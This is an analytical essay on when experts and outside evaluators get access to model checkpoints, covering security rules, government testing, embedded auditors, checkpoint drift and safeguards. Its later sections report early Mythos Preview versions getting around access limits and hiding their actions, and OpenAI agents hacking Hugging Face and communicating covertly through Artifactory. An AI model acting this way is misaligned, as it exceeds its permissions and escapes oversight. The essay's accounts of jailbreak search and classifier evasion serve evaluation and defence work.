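Companies guard their checkpoints more closely as models become more dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists several new rules introduced with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI encrypted checkpoints so that a stolen copy would be useless without the key, and isolated the model more strictly from other systems. It monitored everything the model did in internal use, including its reasoning. Before a model can be used internally, it must now also pass an alignment evaluation, which checks for behaviour its developers do not want.

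OpenAI wrote these rules for its own development work, so they can slow staff too. Encryption should barely delay an authorised tester, because software can unlock the file. Isolation causes more trouble if a test needs a website or an outside program. The alignment evaluation causes the clearest delay, since a staff biologist would have to wait for the result unless OpenAI exempts safety testing. OpenAI has not published how long the evaluation takes.

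Suppose that, in the earlier example with 60 days between the first useful checkpoint and release, a security check adds two days to each ten-day round of expert red teaming. Staff then complete five rounds instead of six, and a partner with a standing agreement completes four instead of five. Each loses one round, so the check slows testing without giving employees a further advantage.

Outside partners must meet additional rules, though, because the company has to trust their computers as well as its own. Access is harder to arrange if they want to follow the training itself. Apollo Research acknowledges that inspecting post-training closely requires access to "some of the most sensitive IP in the world".

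In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law should require anyone who receives an unreleased model, or one with weakened safeguards, to have protections that match the damage a thief could do with it. This is reasonable, but a partner may have to improve its security again for each more dangerous model, and a small evaluator that qualified last year might not qualify this year. Security is therefore the cause of delay most likely to get worse for outsiders, whereas employees can rely on the company's own defences.

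Monitoring could also conflict with an outside partner's wish to keep its test questions private, because a system that records everything a model does will record those questions too. The company could keep the records away from the people who choose training data, but the partner would have to trust the company to do so.

OpenAI's security rules make early access harder to provide but do not prevent it, since the company gave SecureBio a helpful-only checkpoint of Astra despite them. OpenAI has also not attributed the short access windows for Astra to these rules.

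### Mythos 5.1 and the British and European agencies

Even a trusted government partner can fail to get a model. The *Financial Times* reported that UK AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to approved organisations on September 1, 2026, although comparable American organisations did. British officials reportedly feared that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the report without independent confirmation.

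UK AISI's existing relationship with Anthropic did not guarantee it access to the next model. In April the institute had tested Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete its simulated 32-step attack on a network, which the model did in three of ten attempts. The institute had also spent much of 2025 attacking Anthropic's safeguards at the company's invitation.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more such refusals because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, worried about the precedent and said the British institute has more capacity than US CAISI. If he is right, leaving the British institute out could make the testing worse as well as delay it.

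But withholding one model may not reflect a policy. The British government told ITPro that UK AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. The Next Web suggested waiting for Anthropic's next frontier model, which turned out to be Mythos 5.2 in November. If UK AISI received that model before launch, the September decision looks more like an exception.

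The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks. By then Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. Some of the delay may have been outside Anthropic's control, because the American government had temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June.

Political delays are hard to plan for, since one model may reach a foreign agency on time and the next may not. A staff biologist in San Francisco can usually keep working despite them. But export rules can also apply to employees, because American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. And hiring solves only the company's problem, since another virologist at Anthropic would not give the British government its own assessment of a model.

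### The delays of hiring

Hiring an expert also takes time. The company has to find a suitable one, check their background and wait for them to leave their current job. Senior scientists in Britain often have to give three months' notice, while two weeks is customary in the United States. The new employee then needs time to learn the company's tools.

Whether this wait is worthwhile depends on how many models the company tests and how many days an outside evaluator loses on each. Suppose the company needs six months to get a virologist working and one month to agree terms with an experienced evaluator, so the virologist starts 150 days later. If the evaluator has a standing agreement and loses only five days on each model, the virologist makes up the difference after 30 models. If the company negotiates new terms for each model and the evaluator loses 25 days each time, the virologist makes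 up the difference after six.

Anthropic released a new model roughly every two or three months in the second half of 2026. At that pace, 30 models would take at least five years, and six would take 12 to 18 months. The 12-month contract that Google DeepMind offered its chemist might therefore end before the company had recovered the time it spent hiring. The wait also starts again when an employee leaves.

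The calculation applies only to a company starting without a virologist. A company that already employs several can keep testing while it looks for another. The calculation also covers only the number of days, not what people do with them, which may matter more, as the work of building gpt-oss's tests and Claude's nuclear classifier suggests. But it shows that speed is a good argument for hiring mainly where companies keep renegotiating with outsiders, which they could choose to stop doing.

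### Government access and outside auditors

A standing agreement avoids repeated negotiation, but the company can still decide which models to share, as UK AISI found. The United States has moved towards a more regular arrangement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The full 30 days would include 20 to 22 business days, just meeting the 20 that evaluators recommend. But 30 days is the maximum, so a company could presumably provide a model much later.

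The word "voluntary" may also be misleading. That June, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and ITPro reported that Anthropic offered the government expanded early access to resolve the dispute. Lawfare's analysis concludes that the arrangement amounts to licensing. A government that can delay a release is much more likely than a university to get a model on time. However, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) shows that the public can learn little about how the framework works. The framework also does not directly help foreign institutes or small groups of biologists.

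AI companies could also use outside auditors. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September 2026 and later agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company is also to form an internal team to monitor model safety by December 31, so the plan relies on both employees and outsiders.

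The deadline could get contracts signed quickly, but none of the published commitments gives auditors a right to test checkpoints, so an auditor might only read a company's procedures and never question a model about virology. The accord may also change little at Anthropic, which already had three outside evaluators by October.

### Evaluators placed inside companies

An evaluator already inside the company when training begins does not have to wait for a new access window. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed placing outside teams inside every leading AI company, with ongoing access much like an employee's. The teams would examine training methods as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks.

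Embedding evaluators, like hiring, moves most of the contractual and security work to the beginning. That work is still considerable because, as Anthropic acknowledges, no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, so each company and evaluator has to settle these questions for itself. The role Amodei described is mainly to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and whether its models behave as intended. A biologist looking for misuse would need the same access for a different job. SecureBio or Accenture's red team could do that job if their agreements with Anthropic allow it.

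In September, Anthropic promised evaluators the right to publish without its editorial control, but that freedom is less settled than the announcement suggested. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the October terms, under which Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified. For its November assessment of Anthropic's research, however, METR accepted a much broader right for Anthropic to redact any non-public information.

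A more basic objection is that the company can end the arrangement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. This is a serious weakness if the purpose is to hold Anthropic to account, but it matters less for finding dangerous capabilities early, since Anthropic can also dismiss its own biologists. An outsider who loses access still has an employer, though, and may find it easier to speak up than an employee would.

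A law could make the access harder to withdraw. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, made embedded evaluators one of five principles for American legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of development. The essay appeared on November 30, weeks before Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

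Anthropic's June framework suggested a stronger remedy for late access. A regulator could act if an independent evaluator lacked the time or access to do a proper assessment, with penalties including fines and a ban on releasing further models. The framework also suggested sometimes assigning highly rated evaluators at random, to stop companies from choosing lenient ones. This could make delays worse, because a randomly chosen evaluator might have to learn a company's systems from scratch, though a licence that all companies accepted would at least avoid repeated vetting.

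*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations, with the power to block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If that approval depended on an outside evaluation, starting the evaluation late would delay the launch, so companies would have a commercial reason to give evaluators the first useful checkpoint.

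## Whether results from an early checkpoint hold for the released model

Early access is useful only if what experts learn from an early checkpoint is still true of the released model. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran automated biology tests on several checkpoints, but it ran red teaming and uplift trials on an earlier helpful-only checkpoint because those tests took longer. Slower tests are therefore less likely to cover the released version.

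### How a checkpoint can mislead

Later training can make a model more capable, so an early test may understate its risk. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for what companies should publish about their chemical and biological tests, warns that earlier checkpoints are often less capable than the released model. For example, a checkpoint may have the relevant virology knowledge but not yet be able to carry out a long task with tools.

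Refusals can change even more. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that pretrained checkpoints of open models refused almost nothing, while versions trained to follow instructions refused reliably. In OpenAI's method, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the model first learns from example answers, and then reinforcement learning penalises unsafe answers according to how harmful they are. The company is still changing how the model refuses until this second stage ends, so refusals measured earlier may not match those of the released model.

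Later training can make a model refuse harmful requests more often or less often. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a model that complied with harmful requests more often after direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) reports that the open model OLMo-3.1-32B complied less often after the later stages. An early checkpoint of that model also became more willing to answer harmful requests when researchers showed it examples of an assistant helping with harmless ones, but later checkpoints did not. A red teamer who found this weakness in the early checkpoint would have had to test the final model to learn whether it remained.

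A model's willingness to answer is also a poor guide to its ability. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) tested several models, all now old, on chemistry related to weapons. GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% right on multiple-choice questions harmless enough that the models almost never refused. When the requests were dangerous, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with only 10–15%.

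Helpful-only versions are meant to solve this problem, but the extra training can make a model less capable. STREAM cites an OpenAI model that did worse on two chemical and biological tests without its safeguards than with them. A helpful-only version can also keep some of its reluctance, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

The released model may have different tools and instructions from the checkpoint that was tested. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A refusal rate measured without those instructions would have been wrong for the website, even though the underlying model was the same.

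### Anthropic's red teaming of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's red teamers generally tested Mythos 5.1 using an earlier helpful-only checkpoint, which the company called "representative" of the model. But it ran its automated tests of biological sequence design on the final version.

Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, because it had few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and poor technical calibration, and sometimes misrepresented published findings. Much of the evidence for these weaknesses came from people using the earlier checkpoint, and Anthropic suspected that the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version. If so, the released model was better at this work than the red teaming suggested, and a conclusion based on these weaknesses would understate the risk.

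Anthropic readily found similar weaknesses in the final version, so it kept its conclusion but said the mismatch between the early checkpoint and the final version modestly reduced its confidence. That seems reasonable, but Anthropic did not publish an estimate of how much the two versions differed, so it is hard to judge whether a modest reduction was enough.

Anthropic had better evidence in April than in June for assuming that an early checkpoint is similar to the released model. For Mythos Preview in April, it compared checkpoints on automated tests and concluded that the one its red teamers used had dangerous abilities comparable to those of the released model. For Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not directly compared the helpful-only checkpoint with the final model, and only expected them to be broadly similar. Comparing the two on questions that both will answer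 would take little effort and would show whether they know the same biology, although it might miss a difference in judgement or originality.

Another way around the problem is to give specialists harmless exercises, which they can do with the final version without triggering refusals. Anthropic did this for Mythos 5 with its crop disease exercise. Two of the three teams of general biologists outperformed all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work, done in 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. Anthropic considered this the strongest sign that the model might be able to replace rare experts. The exercise shows that some expert work can wait for the final version if the company sets aside two days for it. It doesn't prove that the earlier checkpoint was weaker, because the red teamers had different tasks.

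### What a trend across checkpoints adds

The release candidate is closest to the model people will use, but Anthropic also considers the trend across earlier checkpoints, which helps show whether the final score is believable.

Suppose three successive checkpoints score 40%, 48% and 55% on a virology test, and the release candidate scores 41%. Someone who had seen the earlier scores would suspect that the model had begun refusing questions or that a tool had broken, and would read the transcripts before reporting that the model was weak at virology. Without those scores, they would have no reason to doubt the 41%. Earlier scores can also show whether an ability was still rising when training stopped, in which case the next model may be more capable.

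Testing several checkpoints also makes it easier to tell real progress from chance. A score of 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or five percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about seven points, so a five-point rise from one checkpoint to the next could easily be luck. If the score rises by five points from each checkpoint to the next across five evenly spaced checkpoints, fitting a straight line to all five scores gives an estimated rise per checkpoint with a standard error of about 1.6 points, which makes chance a much less likely explanation.

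Comparing an early checkpoint with the released model works only if the test stays the same. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that scores on reasoning tests shift with the wording of prompts, the software and the settings used to generate answers. It recommends comparing versions under the same conditions. A test can also become so easy that it no longer shows progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI used an easier multiple-choice format, on which o1 and o3 both scored 59%. On SecureBio's harder format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

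Some companies publish a single figure instead of the trend across checkpoints. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported the highest score that any checkpoint achieved on each automated biology test. This avoids relying on one unusually weak checkpoint. But the best scores may come from different checkpoints, in which case no single checkpoint achieved them all, and readers cannot see whether the ability was rising.

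The trend is also least informative about what human experts find. If experts red-team only one checkpoint, nobody knows whether the model's poor judgement was improving during training. For Mythos 5.1, the best substitute was a comparison with the previous model, Mythos 5, in which biologists who had red-teamed both rated the new model as no more helpful. Such a comparison requires the same experts to come back for the next model.

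### When the released model behaves better

An early checkpoint can also make a model look worse than it will be at release. Anthropic made the first version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on February 24, 2026. During internal use, early versions sometimes took reckless steps to finish a task or got around limits on what they could access. In rare cases they appeared to hide what they had done. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, and nearly all, including the most severe, involved earlier versions.

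Anthropic changed the training several times in response, and some of its most effective changes came after those versions. When it published its account on April 7, six weeks after the first internal release, it described the final model as greatly improved but not entirely free of the behaviour. Someone who judged the final model by the February version would have expected it to behave much worse. The early findings were still useful because they helped Anthropic decide what to change.

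In these incidents the model acted on its own initiative rather than being misused, but they show how quickly training can change a model's behaviour without removing its abilities. The final version kept its hacking skill, which was the main reason Anthropic did not make it generally available.

Testing early also did not guarantee finding the problem early. Anthropic held the model back for a 24-hour review before the February release. This found no sign of consistent hostile goals but missed the most worrying behaviour, and Anthropic later concluded that the review had included too few long tasks. Staff found the behaviour through weeks of ordinary use, which few outside partners get with an unreleased model.

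### The criticism of OpenAI in 2025

The *Financial Times*'s April 2025 report on OpenAI's shortened testing also raised the question of which versions the company tested. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company was still developing. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes OpenAI as calling them "near final".

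OpenAI's reply is more convincing for tests of knowledge than for tests of refusals. A model is unlikely to learn much new virology in its last few days of training, but a small late change can alter what it refuses, as happened when GPT-6.2 Astra was updated during SecureBio's tests. OpenAI could have supported its claim by repeating some of the tests on the released models and publishing both sets of results.

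A more serious complaint in the report was that OpenAI had promised to train models further on specialised data to see how dangerous they could become but, according to The Decoder, had done so only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, gave such a result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. The gap between GPT-4o and those newer models is much larger than the gap between two late checkpoints. Four months later, OpenAI's staff ran this kind of test on gpt-oss itself before releasing it.

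### Longer access means an older version

Outside partners face a trade-off between having more time to test and testing something close to the released model. A partner with only the last eight days before launch will probably test something close to the released model. If the partner gets 55 days, as under the standing agreement in the earlier example, most of the work will be on versions the company later changes. Apollo Research has complained about getting only final checkpoints, while OpenAI's critic objected to tests on unfinished ones. Addressing only one of these complaints would make the other problem worse.

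The evaluation company Andon Labs tested earlier versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that those versions acted more aggressively than Claude Opus 4.6 in simulated competition when told to pursue only a given goal. The final version behaved better in other respects, so this result may already have been out of date when Anthropic published it.

A company can avoid most of the trade-off by letting the partner start early and sending the release candidate as soon as it exists. With 20 days, for example, a partner could spend 17 on early versions and the last three repeating automated tests and retrying its most successful attacks on the release candidate. Staff can do this without asking for access, which gives them an advantage even over a partner who started on the same day, but only a small one if the company sends the release candidate promptly. The company could also run the partner's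 automated tests on the final version itself.

### Whether reports name the tested version

Readers can allow for differences between the tested and released versions of a model only if they know about them. Under the STREAM standard, a company has to state which versions it tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and which safeguards were on. To get full marks, a company that tested only other versions must also estimate how their abilities differ from the released model's. A short description is enough, so Anthropic could have met this requirement for Mythos 5.1 with a few sentences and one comparison.

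Reed and colleagues applied the standard to reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they compared, and at least one fully met eight. They emphasised missing example questions, incomplete accounts of elicitation, and the lack of any statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. They did not single out version naming as a common failing. However, they looked only at automated question sets and left out red teaming and uplift trials, which companies are more likely to run on an older checkpoint.

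*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether outsiders could match a company's safety results to the model it was serving. Seven of the nine companies studied published safety figures, but only Anthropic identified the tested version precisely enough for a customer to request it. Even Anthropic received only partial credit, because some of its figures for dangerous abilities were the highest across several internal checkpoints. In its GPT-5 report, OpenAI used general names such as "gpt-5-thinking" and did not say which of the dated versions available to customers it had tested.

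None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their questions was the one in the report. Abraham and Bucknall used only public information, so an outside partner under contract may know more. But a partner would also need to know whether the company changed the model after testing, as *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out in discussing pre-release audits.

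Even if the tested version exactly matches the one released, the results may not hold for long, because companies can later change the system prompt, classifiers, tools or the rules that determine which model answers a request, often under the same model name. Abraham and Bucknall propose that a company repeat its full evaluation when a change significantly alters the model's abilities or refusals, and log smaller changes publicly.

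### What to repeat before release

Few published studies track how dangerous abilities change while a single leading model is trained, so the best evidence comes from released models and smaller experiments. *FUSE* (2026) covers 12 commercial models released over 41 months. Knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons rose in every model family, but defences against misuse improved in only some. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) follows checkpoints within one stage of post-training. During that stage, a model that had received extra safety data in pretraining came to refuse less often, while its general abilities barely changed.

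Broad abilities found in an early checkpoint therefore carry over fairly well to the released model. If a checkpoint can find the mistake in a difficult virology procedure, the released model probably can too, and the company can start preparing safeguards at once. Someone has to repeat any test the checkpoint fails, because later training may add the missing ability. The kinds of mistake a model makes also tend to persist across versions. Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all struggled with original ideas and gave overconfident plans. How often the released model will make such mistakes is less certain, as Anthropic's doubts about its helpful-only checkpoint show.

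Refusal rates need to be measured again on the release candidate, with the system prompt and tools that users will get. Safeguards also need to be retested, because whether they hold depends on the whole system, and an attack that failed one month may work the next. An attack that worked on an early checkpoint is still useful as a test to repeat. Much of this final testing is quick and automated, but experts have to choose the attacks and judge the answers that are neither clear refusals nor clearly dangerous.

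## Whether expert findings change the model or its safeguards before release

An early finding that still holds at release is useful only if the company has time to act on it. Some fixes take longer than others, and a head start matters much more for those.

### Which safeguards a company can still change

| What the company changes | Last chance for the same model | What an early checkpoint adds |
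|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Before pretraining | Usually nothing until the next model |
| Data for later training stages | Before those stages, unless the company repeats them | Time to trace an ability to its source and retrain |
| Trained refusals | End of post-training | More rounds of retraining |
| Classifiers that read text | Any time, including after launch | Little, since the company can develop them on an older model |
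| Classifiers that read the model's internal activity | Any time, but only once the model exists | Time to tune them to the new model |
| Access limits | Launch day or later | Time to vet the people who will get fuller access |

These deadlines assume that the company runs the model on its own servers, because it cannot change copies that people have downloaded.

Refusal training probably benefits most from an early start, because getting refusals right takes several test cycles. It can also give a developer more options after launch. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI trained it to follow two boundaries in cybersecurity: a normal one and a stricter one that also rules out most requests that could serve either attack or defence. Only because of this training can OpenAI apply the stricter boundary to a suspicious account at any time.

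Text classifiers depend much less on the new model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company built the classifiers it introduced in May 2025. Staff first sorted uses of Claude into three groups: prohibited, possibly legitimate but relevant to weapons, and plainly acceptable. A language model then wrote example conversations of each kind, and Anthropic trained the classifiers on them. A biologist could help with the sorting without seeing an early checkpoint. If someone finds a way past the classifiers after launch, a language model generates many variations on the attack and Anthropic retrains the classifiers on them, aiming to finish within days to weeks. In Anthropic's research, this worked well against similar attacks and less well against different ones.

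For Astra, OpenAI also used classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If they detect signs of upcoming harmful content, the system pauses the answer until a separate check decides whether to block it. Patterns of internal activity differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain and retune the classifiers for each one, and whoever does this needs a checkpoint close to the final version.

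Limiting access can greatly reduce what users can do with a model, without any retraining. On a set of tasks that required demonstrating a security flaw with a working attack, Astra completed 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. A company that learns of a dangerous ability the day before launch can still keep it from the general public if it has already built the access controls.

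### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Changes to the training data are among the few safeguards that users cannot easily undo once a company publishes a model's weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Trained refusals would have been a weak defence, as with gpt-oss. According to NIST, tests by UK AISI and US CAISI found that the safeguards of the earlier Kimi K3 did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw).

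Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced this to security tasks in its reinforcement learning and to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. It removed the security data from both reinforcement learning and mid-training but kept the general coding tasks.

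Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the release version with a checkpoint it had trained on the full data. In each task, the model received the source code and compiled version of a real program with a recently disclosed flaw, along with a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The full-data checkpoint solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the release version solved 81%.

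The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the removal took away about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The model had presumably learned most of the rest from general coding, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product. The removal did move K3.1 Pro from above a rival open model by DeepSeek, which scored 85.7%, to below it.

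A company can therefore use findings from a checkpoint to change the training data for the same release, if that data belongs to a later stage and the company is willing to train again. If Moonshot had tested only its release candidate, it would have had to postpone the launch or publish the more dangerous version. This is good evidence for testing early but weak evidence for employing experts, because an automated test could have shown the rise. Tracing the rise to its sources required access to the training data, which staff have but outside partners seldom get.

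### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 under its ordinary protections. The model was well below the danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it had improved on tests related to biological weapons. After the launch, Anthropic decided to prepare stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for its next most advanced model, even if it did not yet know whether they were necessary, because it expected to need time to refine them.

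In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these protections, although it had still not established that the model required them. The threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use such weapons. Anthropic could not rule this out because Opus 4 had clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the relevant tests. It said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model did not require them.

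The first evidence that led to the decision came from a finished model, before Anthropic reported any result for Opus 4. Anthropic did not publish which Opus 4 checkpoint produced the later evidence or when in training it appeared, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a head start its staff had.

Both staff and outsiders contributed to the later evidence. Opus 4 did better on tasks about acquiring viruses, behaved more worryingly in expert red teaming and was better at using tools. Some outside red teamers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Making that comparison takes experience of several models, which these testers had without working for Anthropic. The same assessment found smaller gains in Claude Sonnet 4, which did not come close to the threshold, so the tests helped Anthropic decide which model needed protection.

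Opus 4 would probably have had the same protections if the experts had started later. Anthropic's policy at the time required them unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. With fewer results, Anthropic would have been less certain of this and would have had reason to keep the protections. It also had to rule out the need for the next, stricter level before launch. If its experts had started too late to do that, the release would probably have been delayed.

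Anthropic did need to start building the protections early, because there were too many to build in the last week before launch. They included more than 100 security controls, such as limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, which make it harder to steal such large files unnoticed. But Anthropic could begin from a forecast, and it tested much of the work without the new model. Before launch, for example, it paid outside researchers for finding ways past the new classifiers while they were running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

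OpenAI prepared for biological risks in much the same way. By June 2025 it had put early versions of its safeguards on models such as o3, which was still below the company's "High" threshold. It used the experience to improve its detection systems and fix problems in how people reviewed flagged conversations. At both companies, the next model benefited from warnings that came out of testing an earlier one.

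### GPT-6 Astra, summer 2026

The Astra case is harder to interpret because OpenAI announced its finding about the model within a few weeks of a separate security incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI halted research work in which its leading models could run code or use tools with internet access, then resumed it piece by piece. OpenAI announced on August 7 that Astra might have "Critical" cyber capability and released the model on September 3.

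OpenAI's posts and system card make it possible to separate most of the changes by cause:

| What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release | Hugging Face incident |
| Isolated programs that run code written by models, and cut risky work off from the internet | Hugging Face incident, with the strictest rules for Astra and other cyber work |
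| Monitored all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face incident |
| Extended that monitoring to all use of Astra with tools | Finding about Astra |
| Paused work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security rules | Finding about Astra |
| Encrypted Astra's checkpoints | Finding about Astra |
| Held back its largest reinforcement-learning run until August 28 | Probably both |
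| Trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests | Unclear |

The delay to Astra's release also seems to have had both causes. OpenAI attributed it to work on protections against people misusing the model and against the model taking unauthorised actions. The Hugging Face incident was an example of unauthorised action. The largest training run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back did not necessarily delay the version OpenAI released in September.

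Astra's better refusals are the change that matters most for misuse, but also the hardest to attribute to the August finding. OpenAI's cyber test uses jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Automated attackers designed these prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so the test favours Astra, which refused 91.5% of the time, over GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 59%. To check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

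Refusals rose even more in biology, from 5.8% of high-risk prompts for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.3% for Astra, even though Astra had stayed below OpenAI's indicative thresholds for "Critical" capability in that area. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which followed on September 22, refused 79.8% and 87.5% of the cyber prompts, although OpenAI rated neither as "Critical". This pattern looks more like the result of a new training method that OpenAI was using broadly than a response to what its experts had found in August. The finding may still have led OpenAI to test the refusals harder, since that testing increased immediately.

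OpenAI's staff seem to have made the first finding, using automated tests and expert judgement, though OpenAI did not name the experts. The company planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model's capabilities afterwards.

Automated tests could have warned OpenAI about Astra's ability to exploit software flaws, but they could not confirm it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model turns known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was too high because the model might have seen old flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled and used a different one. Staff built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously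 unreported flaws.

The "Critical" threshold also requires success against well-protected real systems, and OpenAI's staff supplied that evidence through long attempts on a browser and an operating system. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, so the case for the "Critical" rating would have been weaker if OpenAI had relied on those results alone. Staff expertise made a difference in this case, although Irregular might have reached the same conclusion with OpenAI's computing power and set-up.

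If OpenAI had first tested Astra's hacking ability on August 31, three days before release, its framework would still have required adequate safeguards, so the public might have received the same protections a few weeks later. But it would have been too late to monitor or encrypt Astra during August. The early finding changed how OpenAI handled the model during development, which a test at the end cannot do. This is the best evidence in either case for testing during development, though an outside specialist with the same checkpoint could have given the same warning.

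In-house testing also led to some fixes for misuse. OpenAI searched for new jailbreaks using automated attackers that could read Astra's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard rules. The attackers found more jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations. The four private firms that found no serious jailbreak could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, but OpenAI's attackers had more information and a lot of computing power. One part of the search used about 200,000 hours on A100-equivalent chips, the same as running 1,000 of them for more than eight days. The extra information and computing power are advantages of working inside the company, but they don't depend on employing many human experts.

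### What companies leave out

Companies rarely publish a log of what their staff found and what the company changed in response, so it is hard to judge how much in-house experts contribute. OpenAI did not say how many new jailbreaks its testers found in Astra, when they found them or which safeguards it changed. The system card's account of the safeguards summarizes an internal report that went to the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leaders before the launch. The full report contains details that could help attackers.

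OpenAI has a good reason to keep those details private, but it could publish the date of each finding, who made it, which safeguard changed and how the retest went. It already puts a dated list of corrections at the top of Astra's system card. Moonshot's comparison shows that a company can also publish the effect of a fix without explaining how to attack the model. Maier suggests other developers could do the same.

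Outside reviewers cannot always fill the gap, because the company decides what they examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and the research group Redwood to cover only July 7 to July 13. Earlier warning signs fell outside those dates. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents were using a software store called Artifactory to communicate with one another in unexpected ways in May, and in early July agents compromised it and caused an outage.

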